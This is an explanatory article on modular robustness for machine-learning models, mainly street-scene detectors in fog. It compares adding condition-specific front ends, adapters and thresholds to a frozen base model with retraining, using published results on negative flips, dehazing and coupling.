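# Modular robustness: adding modules for rain, fog and other conditions to a base model instead of retraining it

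## What is a robustness module?

Modular robustness is a way to improve machine learning models that work well in ordinary conditions but badly in unusual ones. Engineers leave the trained model unchanged and add a separate module for each condition that causes trouble, such as fog or night. The usual alternative is to retrain the model on a wider range of data. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long divided large programs into parts they can write, test and replace separately. Most of the measurements come from cameras on vehicles, though researchers have also tried the design in speech recognition and language models.

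The running example is a street-scene detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and draws a labelled box around each car, bus, truck or pedestrian it finds. Most of its training images show clear days. This bias is common and sometimes intended. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes a collection of street images from 50 cities, most of them German, that deliberately avoids heavy rain and snow. The paper says such weather requires specialised techniques and datasets.

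The detector in this example is the *base model*, the trained model that engineers add modules to. It still works without them. A *condition* is a recognisable change in the input that lowers the model's accuracy, such as fog, rain, night or, for a speech recogniser, background noise. *Robustness* is how well the model maintains its accuracy when the condition changes.

This research often uses two accuracy scores, and higher is better for both. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds the labelled objects without raising false alarms, averaged over object classes and over strict and lenient confidence cut-offs. In the variant mAP50, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is used for models that label every pixel. For each class, it divides the number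 of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over classes.

### How far an unprotected model falls

*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a weather-resistant design for pixel-labelling models, lists the scores of ordinary models on Cityscapes with and without artificial fog. In dense fog, BiSeNetV2, a small network built for speed, drops from 69.1% to 54.2% mIoU, and DDRNet, another fast network, drops from 77.8% to 56.1%. Larger models score higher without fog, but their scores also fall when it is added.

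| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clear | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNetV2 | 3.4 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| DDRNet | 5.7 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| SegFormer | 64.1 | 81.0 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| Mask2Former | 107 | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 |

*mIoU in per cent, from Leta and colleagues.*

Both small networks lose more than half of the total in light fog alone. The images come from Foggy Cityscapes, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced. Software adds fog to real photographs taken in clear weather, and each foggy copy keeps the labels of its original. In the standard model of uniform fog, the colour that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is R·t + L·(1 − t), where R is the object's own colour, L is the grey of the fog, and t = e^(−βd) is the share of light that gets through. The coefficient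 β sets the fog's density. Leta and colleagues call β = 0.02 dense, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m according to *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019). Their light fog, at β = 0.005, leaves about 600 m. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km.

The ranking is different in real weather. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of Swiss road scenes, covers fog, night, rain and snow, as well as "normal" conditions (daytime, good visibility, no precipitation, no snow on the ground). Each adverse recording has only one of the four adverse conditions, and the team kept only the stretches where it was intense. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from another dataset, BDD100K, and tested them on ACDC. Relative to clear weather, mAP50 fell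 by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 0–3% in fog. They summarise robustness as the average score in the four adverse conditions divided by the score in clear weather, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.80.

Accuracy on pedestrians fell by 9–13% in the ACDC fog images, so this test does not show that real fog is harmless. The images contain 23 buses and 2,134 cars, but the score weights the two classes equally, so good results on a few easy buses can hide losses in other classes. The clear and foggy images also come from different datasets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fog from that of different streets and cameras. Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem by showing the same scenes with and without fog, but its fog is uniform and its depth estimates leave visible artefacts. The two studies also measure different tasks. Dense artificial fog clearly does serious damage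 to pixel-labelling models, while for detectors on real roads, the evidence suggests that night is the larger problem.

How much a lost detection matters depends on the distance a car needs to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calculates this as the distance covered before the brakes act plus the braking distance. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, the total is about 26 m on dry asphalt and about 51 m on wet asphalt. In the paper's simulations of a car approaching a stop sign, fog and low light weakened recognition the most. Bad weather can therefore both delay recognition and increase the distance a car needs to stop.

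### Three places to attach a module

A *robustness module* is a separately trained part that engineers add to the base model to handle one condition and can later remove or replace. The base model's weights (the numbers set by its own training) stay *frozen*, or unchanged, while engineers train the module. A *router* selects which modules to apply to an input, and how strongly. It may switch each module fully on or off, or blend several at different strengths.

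*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses "module" more broadly, to include parts that are trained together with the rest of the network from the beginning. It also gives the theoretical reason to expect modules to help with robustness. If each module corresponds to one independent mechanism in the world, then a change in that mechanism should require updating only that module. Experiments are needed to determine whether fog is such a mechanism for a neural network.

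*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that first turn a context c into parameters θ(c) and then predict from the input x with f(x; θ(c)). With a weather module, c is the condition, such as fog or night, and θ(c) consists of the frozen weights plus a small part specific to that condition. That part can act before, inside or after the base model.

A foggy image might show a pedestrian 50 m away when visibility is 150 m. By the formula above, only about 37% of the pedestrian's light reaches the camera, and the grey of the fog supplies the rest. The base model might still draw a box around the pedestrian, but with a confidence of 0.15. If the system discards every box below 0.25, the pedestrian will be missing from the output.

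A *front end* alters the input before it reaches the base model. For example, a haze-removing network can increase the contrast of the foggy image, and the base model then processes the result instead of the original. If this restores the pedestrian's outline, the confidence may rise above 0.25. *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a well-known system that adjusts each image before a detector processes it. However, the adjusting network and the detector were trained together, so the detector does not stay frozen and the front end is not a module in the strict sense.

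An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters inside the network. It leaves the foggy image unchanged. Layer by layer, the network turns pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that respond to edges, then to textures, then to parts of objects. Fog shifts those numbers. At chosen layers, the fog adapter corrects them or, in the common variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adjusts the weight matrices that compute them. If the correction is good, the later layers receive roughly the features they would have received on a clear day, and the model's confidence rises.

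The last option acts after the model, changing the decision but not the image or the network. In fog, the system keeps every box with a confidence above, say, 0.10, so it keeps the box around the pedestrian, which still has a confidence of 0.15. The module is a single number, the threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a frozen detector, YOLOv8x, and one threshold per type of weather. For each type, they took n labelled images and computed R(τ), the average share of objects that the detector misses at threshold τ. They then chose the highest τ for which (n·R(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) stays within a set limit, here 20%. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the next image. If new images resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of missed objects stays within the limit.

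On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. Separate thresholds held misses to 18.8–19.4% in every type of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night, and reducing misses to 20% led to between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, which few drivers would tolerate from a braking system. The detector never finds 11–18% of objects at any threshold, and no later decision can recover them. When Taylor and colleagues combined misses and false alarms into a single penalty, separate weather thresholds did no better than one common threshold (0.98 to 1.03 times the penalty). The weather thresholds limit misses in each condition, but they do not make the detector any better at telling objects from fog.

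### Loose coupling

The word "module" suggests, as it does in software engineering, that one part can be changed without changing the others. Engineers call two parts of a program *loosely coupled* when each depends only on the other's stated interface, the agreed form in which they exchange information. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic demonstration. It divides a small program that builds an alphabetical index of lines of text in two ways. In the first design, every major part read the text directly from memory, where the characters were packed four to a machine word, so a programmer who wanted to change the packing had to rewrite every module. In the second design, one module stored the text, and the others called it to get "character c of word w in line r". The packing could then change without affecting the other modules.

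Both designs had modules with defined interfaces, but they differed in how much each module depended on the details of the others. Parnas remarked that the notorious problem systems of the day were often highly modularised.

The fog modules do not all pass the same test equally well. A front end outputs an image, a stated format that any detector accepts, but the format leaves out much that matters to a neural network, such as the faint artefacts that haze removal can leave. A threshold needs only the confidence scores. An adapter depends closely on its base model because it works on internal features that have no specified meaning and differ between networks. The base model needs none of its modules, but a change to it can spoil all of them. Taylor and colleagues kept their detector frozen partly because further training would have invalidated every threshold they had set.

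### What a module has to do

For the software comparison to hold, a robustness module needs three properties.

1. It leaves the base model unchanged when it is off. On a clear day, with the fog module inactive, the outputs should be identical to those of the original detector.
2. Engineers can train it alone, without altering the base model and without the other modules at hand. A team that adds a snow module should not need the fog data.
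3. It works alongside other modules. If the rain module and the fog module each help separately, they should still help when both are active. The loss that appears when they do not is called *interference*.

Freezing the base model's weights and making the module removable almost guarantees the first property, provided that the router does not switch on the fog module under a clear sky. The second depends largely on how engineers organise the training, and many systems that look modular lack it. Leta and colleagues, for instance, call their design plug-and-play but train the segmentation network along with the part they add. The design does not guarantee the third property, because two modules that were not trained together may change the same features in incompatible ways.

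There are also two alternatives to adding modules. One is to train the base model further on foggy or rainy images. This needs no router or other extra parts, but it risks *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns from new data. The other is a *jointly trained model*, a single model that learns from all conditions together from the start. For example, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained on half clear and half foggy images outperformed one trained on clear images at all ten fog levels, by up to 0.32 on a strict form of mAP that runs from 0 to 1. A clear-weather base model is therefore the weakest baseline for a fog module, and outperforming it doesn't show that the module is better than either alternative.

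## Why add a module instead of retraining?

The engineers of the street-scene detector can respond to its failures in fog by retraining it or by adding a fog module. The software-engineering argument for the module has four premises:

1. Retraining changes a model's behaviour on inputs that the engineers did not mean to affect.
2. A module on a frozen base model leaves those inputs alone.
3. Engineers can build, test and replace the module without reworking the rest of the system.
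4. The module improves accuracy in fog about as much as retraining would.

If all four premises hold, adding a module brings the same benefit as retraining with less risk and work. Only direct comparisons can show whether a module matches the accuracy of retraining. The other premises depend on how learned systems react to change, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Entanglement

In Parnas's better design, a programmer could change how the program stored its text by rewriting one module. But training sets all of a neural network's weights together to reduce a single error score. The filters that detect a pedestrian in fog therefore also help detect cars in sunshine, and the network has no separate part that handles pedestrians on clear days.

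*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes a problem it calls *entanglement*. In a model with inputs x₁ to xₙ, a shift in the distribution of x₁ may change the weights on all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The paper sums this up as "changing anything changes everything" and extends it to learning settings and the choice of training data. It draws on experience with live systems at Google and reports no experiments.

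Entanglement is a reason to avoid retraining, but also a reason to doubt that learned modules will stay separate. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 software engineers at Microsoft and received 551 replies to a survey of 4,195 staff. They concluded that learned components are harder to handle as distinct modules than ordinary software, for two reasons. First, models do not extend easily. For example, an English language model and a separate model for ordering pizza will not work together unless someone trains them together. Second, models affect each other's training and tuning even when their code is separate, so improving one can make the whole system worse. These conclusions come from engineers' accounts, and the study did not measure how often such failures occur. The pizza example is also dated, since one large language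 model can now take the order in English or French. It can do so because its training covered both languages, which is consistent with the original point.

If the base model is a frozen detector, training a fog module cannot change the detector's weights. If a snow module is trained separately on the same detector, neither module's training can affect the other's. But when the system runs, an active module can still change the detector's output by altering its input or features.

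### Forgetting and negative flips

Training the detector further on foggy images alone can make it less accurate on clear days. The training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on foggy images, and the error score does not include mistakes on clear ones, so weights that matter for clear days can change. This loss of accuracy is called forgetting, and mixing clear images into the new training data limits it.

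Even when average accuracy does not fall, individual answers can break. A *negative flip* is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate over N test inputs as

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the correct label and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

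An example from Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, shows how much an average can hide. They replaced an image classifier trained on half the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, with a bigger network trained on all of them. On the original classes the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the images flipped from right to wrong. Per 10,000 images, this gives:

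| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 6,831 | 614 |
| Old model wrong | 937 | 1,618 |

*Calculated from the error and flip rates in Ricci and colleagues.*

The update fixed 937 answers and broke 614, but the error rate reflects only the net gain of 323.

Flips can occur even when the data and design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences favour each network, replacing one with the other turns correct answers into wrong ones on about 5.2% of the images and leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

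Updating a language model can also cause flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared two generations of the Qwen model on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the newer model wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older model had answered correctly. That is 29% of the older model's correct answers, or 12% of all questions under the formula above. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since flips were concentrated where the older model had low confidence. On school mathematics problems, where the older model was far more accurate, the newer model wrongly answered only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the older model had answered correctly.

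These figures overstate the risk of a modest update, because the image classifiers were trained from scratch, which Ricci and colleagues describe as the hardest case. Engineers adding fog images would usually continue from the existing weights. Some training methods also reduce the risk. Yan and colleagues introduced *focal distillation*, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old model got right. In their test with two training runs of the same architecture, this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Ricci and colleagues' method reduced the 6.14% in their example to 3.49%. Neither method brought the rate to zero.

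### What a frozen base model guarantees

With the module off, the negative flip rate is exactly zero. The system then computes the same function as the base model, so new(x) = old(x) for every input x, and there can be no input where old(x) is correct and new(x) is wrong. This is true for any test set, so no testing is needed to establish it. The guarantee holds only if everything else stays the same, including image preparation, confidence thresholds and any running averages that the network updates in use. Yan and colleagues observe the same about copying the old model, and add the drawback that a copy corrects no errors.

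Once the module is on, the proof no longer applies, and answers that were right can become wrong. A haze-removing network, for instance, might blur away a distant cyclist whom the detector had found in the untouched image. Suppose the router activates the fog module on a share p of all inputs, and the base model is right on a share a of those. Only the inputs in that second share can flip, so NFR ≤ p·a. If the module is active on 5% of images and the base model is right on 60% of those, at most 3% of all images can flip. Retraining offers no such limit. But on a drive that is foggy throughout, p is 1 and the limit rises to 60%.

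Engineers therefore have to count flips with the module switched on. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that keeps a single answer model and adds a part that can only withhold answers. The threshold for withholding is set on separate images, based on how many originally correct answers would be lost. A fog module can produce new wrong answers as well as suppress right ones.

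The guarantee also no longer holds if the base model is replaced. *MUSCLE* (2024) studied updates to language models with task-specific adapters and found flip rates above 60% in some cases. Summarisation had many flips partly because its score is continuous, so even a slight drop counts as a flip. Training another adapter for compatibility with the old version reduced the flips and kept most of the accuracy gains.

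A team could also get a flip rate of zero on clear days without small modules, by keeping the old detector, training a second one on fog, and sending only foggy images to the second. The guarantee comes from leaving the old model unchanged and available, and a small module avoids storing a second full model. Sheng and Lu tried a related idea with language models, using the older model for the 10% of inputs most likely to flip. Accuracy rose 1.8 points in one of the three cases they report, stayed the same in another and fell 0.3 points in the third, because the fallback also discarded correct new answers.

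### An early test with clouds

Menik and Ramaswamy (2023), in *Towards Modular Machine Learning Solution Development*, tested the engineering case directly. Their main task was to sort satellite images into ten types of land use, such as forest or housing, when clouds partly cover the ground. They used software to add clouds to clear images from EuroSAT, a public dataset. To imitate a shortage of labels, they used only 20% of the labelled images for the classification task. They used the other 80%, without labels, to train a network that removes clouds from images.

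They then compared three systems, all with the same classifier design:

- an end-to-end classifier trained on cloudy images
- the cloud remover followed by a classifier trained on the remover's output
- the cloud remover followed by a classifier trained on clear images

The most accurate system used a classifier trained on the remover's output, and it beat the end-to-end model by 11.34%. The system with the clear-image classifier was the least accurate.

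Only the last-placed system in this ranking is a front end on a frozen base model. Its classifier was trained without cloudy images or the cloud remover's output. In the winning system, the classifier had adapted to the remover's output, so it was not an independent base model. The last-placed system had the harder task because it used no labelled cloudy images, but its result does not support the idea that a clear-weather model plus a front end outperforms a model trained for the condition.

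Menik and Ramaswamy attribute the winning margin to the unlabelled images, which the cloud remover could use and the end-to-end model could not, so the margin also reflects more than modularity. They then compressed each system into a single network by *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing system's outputs. The network distilled from the winning system was 10% more accurate than the one distilled from the end-to-end model, which supports their explanation. A single network trained on the modular system's outputs could therefore keep most of that system's advantage.

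The end-to-end model processed 56,700 images in 63.83% less time than the faster modular system. Distilling the modular system removed most of this delay but also fused its parts together. Menik and Ramaswamy compare this to compiling a program, which makes it run faster but leaves its parts unreadable to people. To change the cloud remover, engineers would have to go back to the modular version and distil it again.

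The cloud remover also helped with a second task, predicting an image's near-infrared band from its cloudy visible colours. A network trained on the remover's output made smaller errors than one trained end to end, though the combined system was again slower. The remover was reused without further training, but the network that took its output was again trained to suit it.

The best evidence for replaceable parts comes from Menik and Ramaswamy's test with noisy images. They added random noise to the cloudy images, and the accuracy of both the end-to-end model and the winning modular system dropped sharply. They then trained the cloud remover further on noisy, unlabelled images and put it back in front of the unchanged classifier. Accuracy was roughly double what it had been with the old remover. Retraining the end-to-end model would have required labelled noisy images.

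The swap probably worked so well because both versions of the remover had the same target. Software had added the clouds, so every cloudy image had a clear original to aim for. Images of real clouds have no such original, because a satellite cannot photograph the same ground with and without cloud at the same moment. Real clouds can also hide the ground completely and cast shadows nearby. The study used small networks and one image dataset, and tested the remover on the same kind of artificial cloud it had learned from. It did not count negative flips and scored the swap only on noisy images, so it is unknown whether the new remover made correct answers wrong on images without noise.

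Adding a module worked less well in a smaller experiment with text. To rate Spanish product reviews, Menik and Ramaswamy translated them into English before passing them to a multilingual rating model. Accuracy was under one percentage point lower than when the model was given the Spanish text, and the process was much slower. The translator did not help because the rating model had already been trained on Spanish reviews.

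### Cutting a trained network into parts

Another line of research tries to divide trained networks into modules, which gives a rough measure of how entangled those networks are. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview by one of the laboratories involved, describes the basic method. Researchers extract one module per class from a network that distinguishes several classes, and others can then reuse or replace those modules without retraining. In the lab's work on translation, adding a module let a model handle a new language.

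Dividing a network into modules usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) found a loss in all nine combinations of dataset and model it tested. For recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) reports an average loss of 0.58% when modules are reused.

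The size of the modules is a better indication of entanglement. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that one earlier method produced modules that each kept 76.21% of the network's weights. Two modules of that size must share at least 52% of the weights, so they are hardly separate parts. Qi and colleagues measure this *coupling* as the number of elements two modules share divided by the number found in either. They add it to the error score during training so that the network learns to use different filters for different classes. Their modules keep 14.58% of the filters, and accuracy falls by 1.13 percentage points, compared with 2.89 for an earlier method. Low coupling is therefore achievable, but the network has to be trained for it from the beginning, so this approach doesn't help a team that already has a finished detector.

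These modules also divide the network by class, whereas fog affects every class at once. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) found that even in networks trained for modularity, the modules share many weights in the first layers and far fewer in deeper ones. Early layers respond to edges and contrast, which fog weakens. A network that splits into "bus" and "pedestrian" modules may therefore still have no part that an engineer could replace to deal with fog.

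### An interface without a specification

The main objection to the software argument is that engineers cannot completely specify a neural network's output. The request for "character c of word w in line r" fully describes what Parnas's storage module had to return, so a programmer could replace the module with any other that satisfied it. For a haze-removing network, engineers can specify the image's size and range of pixel values, but not which image it should return for each foggy input. Sculley and colleagues explain that people use machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary code without relying on data.

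Two haze removers can therefore have identical interfaces but affect the detector very differently, and the one that produces better-looking images may even make detection worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that learns to compensate for a badly calibrated input signal. When another team corrects the signal, the model still compensates, and its predictions get worse. A classifier trained on a cloud remover's output, like the winning one in the satellite study, could likewise become less accurate if the remover were replaced by one that leaves fewer artefacts. Menik and Ramaswamy themselves list as an open problem that models which perform well alone sometimes perform poorly together.

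One response is to write contracts that cover behaviour as well as format. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose "symbolic seams", which are checkpoints between the learned parts of a system. Each seam has a declared type for what enters and leaves, and a versioned set of rules. It checks each object that passes through and records the result. The type can include statistical properties, such as how closely confidence scores must match actual accuracy. A team that replaces one module needs to recheck only that module and the contracts on either side, provided those contracts still hold.

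Such a contract for the fog module might require the detector behind it to miss at most 20% of the objects in a fixed set of labelled foggy images. Taylor and colleagues' weather thresholds already work much like this. But neither the thresholds nor the contract guarantees performance in types of fog that the labelled images lack. Schuler and colleagues present a design without experiments, and say it is an open question how a contract can describe variable outputs and still be checkable. They also concede that end-to-end training can perform better because it exploits the dependencies between parts that seams are meant to restrict.

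The objection weakens the claim that engineers can replace a module without reworking the rest of the system. A new haze remover has to be tested with the detector that uses its output, and if the detector or its thresholds were tuned to the old remover, they may need adjusting too. But the objection is not a reason to retrain instead, since a retrained detector has no written specification either.

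## Does cleaning the input help the model behind it?

A front end is the most loosely coupled kind of robustness module because it outputs an ordinary image or sound recording. Several groups have recently measured whether the model behind it makes fewer mistakes on the cleaned input.

### Inverting the fog equation

The standard model of fog treats each pixel as a mixture of the object's colour in clear air, or *scene*, and the colour of the fog, or *airlight*:

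observed = t × scene + (1 − t) × airlight

The airlight comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera, and the model uses a single value of it for the whole image. As before, t = e^(−βd) is the share of the object's light that gets through. Anyone who knows t and the airlight can solve for the scene:

scene = (observed − (1 − t) × airlight) / t

For the pedestrian 50 m away in dense fog, β = 0.02 and therefore t = 0.368. If the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the road behind it 100 and the fog 220, then the coat appears in the image at 0.368 × 40 + 0.632 × 220 = 154, and the road at 176. Fog has reduced the difference between them from 60 levels to 22. The inversion gives (154 − 139) / 0.368 = 41 for the coat, which matches the original 40 to within rounding.

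The calculation depends heavily on the distance, which a single photograph does not record. If the system estimates that the pedestrian is 60 m away, the coat comes out at 1, almost pure black. At 40 m it comes out at 73. Dividing by t also amplifies the camera's noise by a factor of 2.7 at 50 m and 20 at 150 m. At 150 m the coat and the road differ by only three levels in the foggy image, so even the exact value of t would give a grainy result.

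Early methods estimated t with rules of thumb. The best known, the dark channel prior, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor image contains a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour channel. If even the darkest values in a patch are bright, the method attributes the brightness to fog. The assumption about dark pixels fails for white vans and open sky.

A learned restorer replaces the inversion with a neural network that turns a foggy image into a clear one, usually without needing distances as input. It typically learns from clear photographs paired with copies to which software has added fog. Because the network has learned what streets usually look like, it can fill in plausible detail where the equation is unstable, though some of that detail will be wrong.

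### Training for appearance or for the task

Most restorers learn to match the clear image by minimising the average of ‖F(foggy) − clear‖², where F is the front end and the expression is the squared difference between restored and clear pixels. Researchers often report the result as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for 8-bit images is 10·log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels means the mean squared error has fallen to a tenth of its previous value. PSNR weights every pixel equally, so errors in a large patch of sky can affect it more than errors on a distant cyclist.

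The alternative is to train the front end to reduce the errors of the model behind it. Engineers place F in front of the base model M and minimise the error of M(F(foggy)) against the correct labels. The error signal passes back through M, but only F's weights change. This method needs labelled images but no clear copy of each one, so F can train on photographs of real fog.

Two systems from 2024 illustrate the two approaches. In *Robust ADAS*, Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024) trained a front end for appearance. They used software to add fog, rain and snow to clear road images from the KITTI dataset, then trained a network to recover the originals. They also included the clear images in the training set, each as its own target, so the network could learn to leave good images alone. The front end fed YOLOv8n, a small detector trained only on clear images, which scored 80% mAP50 in clear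 weather. In extreme artificial fog, the front end raised the score from 4% to 70% without any change to the detector. The test was favourable because the same software produced the weather for training and testing. They also did not compare the result with a detector retrained on the foggy images.

*A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (Barbato, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) introduces SyMPIE, a front end that cleans images before they reach the model. For each image, a small network estimates a filter that sharpens or smooths, a matrix that remixes the colour channels, and a constant colour shift, and a second step applies all three. The team trained SyMPIE in front of a frozen image classifier and then reused it with other networks and for pixel labelling, where accuracy rose by about 5% in relative terms. SyMPIE takes about 2 billion operations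 to process a full HD image, compared with 343 billion for the classifier ResNet50.

The fog equation suggests why such a simple correction can help but falls short. When t is the same everywhere, inverting the equation takes only a multiplication and a shift, which SyMPIE can perform. But t is higher for a nearby car than for a distant one, and SyMPIE applies one correction to the whole image.

### Detectors that have learned only clear weather

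Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, kept one detector fixed and changed only the front end. On Foggy Cityscapes with β = 0.01, a visibility of about 300 m, the detector scored 0.2295 mAP, compared with 0.2560 on the clear originals. DehazeFormer, a widely used haze-removing network, raised the score to 0.2379 as downloaded, recovering about a third of the loss. After the team trained it on Foggy Cityscapes, the score rose to 0.2557, recovering almost all of the loss.

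The downloaded network did no better than CLAHE, a 1990s contrast filter that involves no learning, which scored 0.2383. MITNet, another learned restorer, lowered the score to 0.2251. Two systems based on general image generators scored lower still, at 0.2009 and 0.1941, although part of this loss may come from resizing, which shifts objects away from their labelled positions.

The near-perfect result also depends on one method of generating artificial fog. On a real foggy photograph, the specially trained DehazeFormer distorted the colours and overcorrected. Aryashad and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reverse the effect of the fog-making software, which is easier than removing real fog.

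A front end can also help one model and harm another. MSR, a second contrast filter, raised the detector's score slightly, to 0.2318. With the same filter, a model that labels pixels and separates individual objects fell from 57.9 to 50.7 on its own accuracy score.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, found an even wider spread. They put six haze removers in front of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and tested them on HazyDet, a collection of hazy images taken from drones. They tested each remover with a detector trained on clear images and with one trained on that remover's output.

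| Front end | PSNR (dB) | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on dehazed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| SpA-GAN | 14.95 | 47.3 | 63.1 |
| LFD-Net | 15.70 | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| ASTA | 17.20 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| DCIL | 16.03 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DehazeFormer | 23.27 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| PSMB-Net | 15.37 | 65.0 | 68.9 |

*mAP50 in per cent, from Zhou and colleagues.*

With the clear-weather detector, three of the six front ends lowered the detection score. PSNR was a poor predictor of which ones would help. PSMB-Net gave the best detection although its PSNR was almost 8 decibels lower than DehazeFormer's. ASTA had the second-highest PSNR but made detection worse.

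Zhou and colleagues do not say which images they used to train the detector with no front end in the last column. The images were most likely hazy, since the detector's score rises from 55.4 to 68.0. If so, the retrained detector alone scored 3 points higher than the frozen detector with the best front end, and adding a front end to the retrained detector raised its score by at most 0.9 points.

PSMB-Net, the best haze remover for detection, did much worse than DehazeFormer on pixel labelling, so a team cannot assume that one haze remover suits every model. On drone images with artificial fog, PSMB-Net raised the mIoU of a model trained on clear images from 14.9% to only 17.7%, while DehazeFormer raised it to 30.4%. That nearly equals the 31.0% of the adapted model with no haze remover. Combining adaptation with DehazeFormer gave 36.2%.

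### Detectors that have already learned fog

In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector to find drones, with fog added to 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the training images. They tested each detector on clear images, on images with five densities of artificial fog, and on the same foggy images after DehazeFormer had cleaned them.

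In fog, detectors trained only on clear images missed more drones but raised few extra false alarms. Cleaning the images recovered only part of the lost performance at every fog density. When the training data included fog, detectors often scored nearly the same on foggy and cleaned images, and sometimes slightly better on the foggy ones.

The same pattern appears when a tracker links the detections into a path through a video. The tracking score, MOTA, is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects. Errors include misses, false alarms and confused identities. A perfect tracker scores 1, and the score falls below 0 when errors outnumber true objects.

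| Training images | Clear video | Medium fog | Medium fog, cleaned | Dense fog | Dense fog, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

*Average MOTA over four videos and three detector sizes with the ByteTrack tracker, calculated from Pouladi and colleagues' results.*

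In dense fog, cleaning the video more than tripled the average score of the clear-trained detectors but slightly lowered the average for both groups trained on fog. The fog-trained detectors scored higher on the raw foggy video than the clear-trained ones did on the cleaned video, and training on fog did not lower their scores on clear video. In medium fog, cleaning still raised the fog-trained detectors' scores by 0.02 to 0.03.

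Results varied widely around the averages. In one video with medium fog, cleaning raised the smallest clear-trained detector's score from 0.265 to 0.988. In the densest fog on the same video, it lowered the largest clear-trained detector's score from 0 to −0.578, because that detector had found nothing in the raw fog but produced many false alarms after cleaning. The sample was small, with only four videos, and all the fog was artificial. The restorer had also trained on fog from the same software, which should have improved its results.

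### Clear days and real haze

A front end that is always on also alters images that need no cleaning. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, built a pipeline in which a small detector marks regions that probably contain objects, a network called AOD-NetX removes haze with extra attention to those regions, and a larger detector processes the result. On Foggy Cityscapes, the pipeline raised the larger detector's mAP in fog from 0.485 to 0.615 but lowered it on clear images from 0.564 to 0.490. They attribute the loss to training mostly on foggy images, which did not teach the network to preserve clear ones. They propose a haze estimator that would switch the cleaning off on clear days.

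AOD-Net, the simpler network that AOD-NetX extends, raised the score on the same clear images to 0.681. These images had no fog to remove, so changes in contrast or colour may explain part of these front ends' effect.

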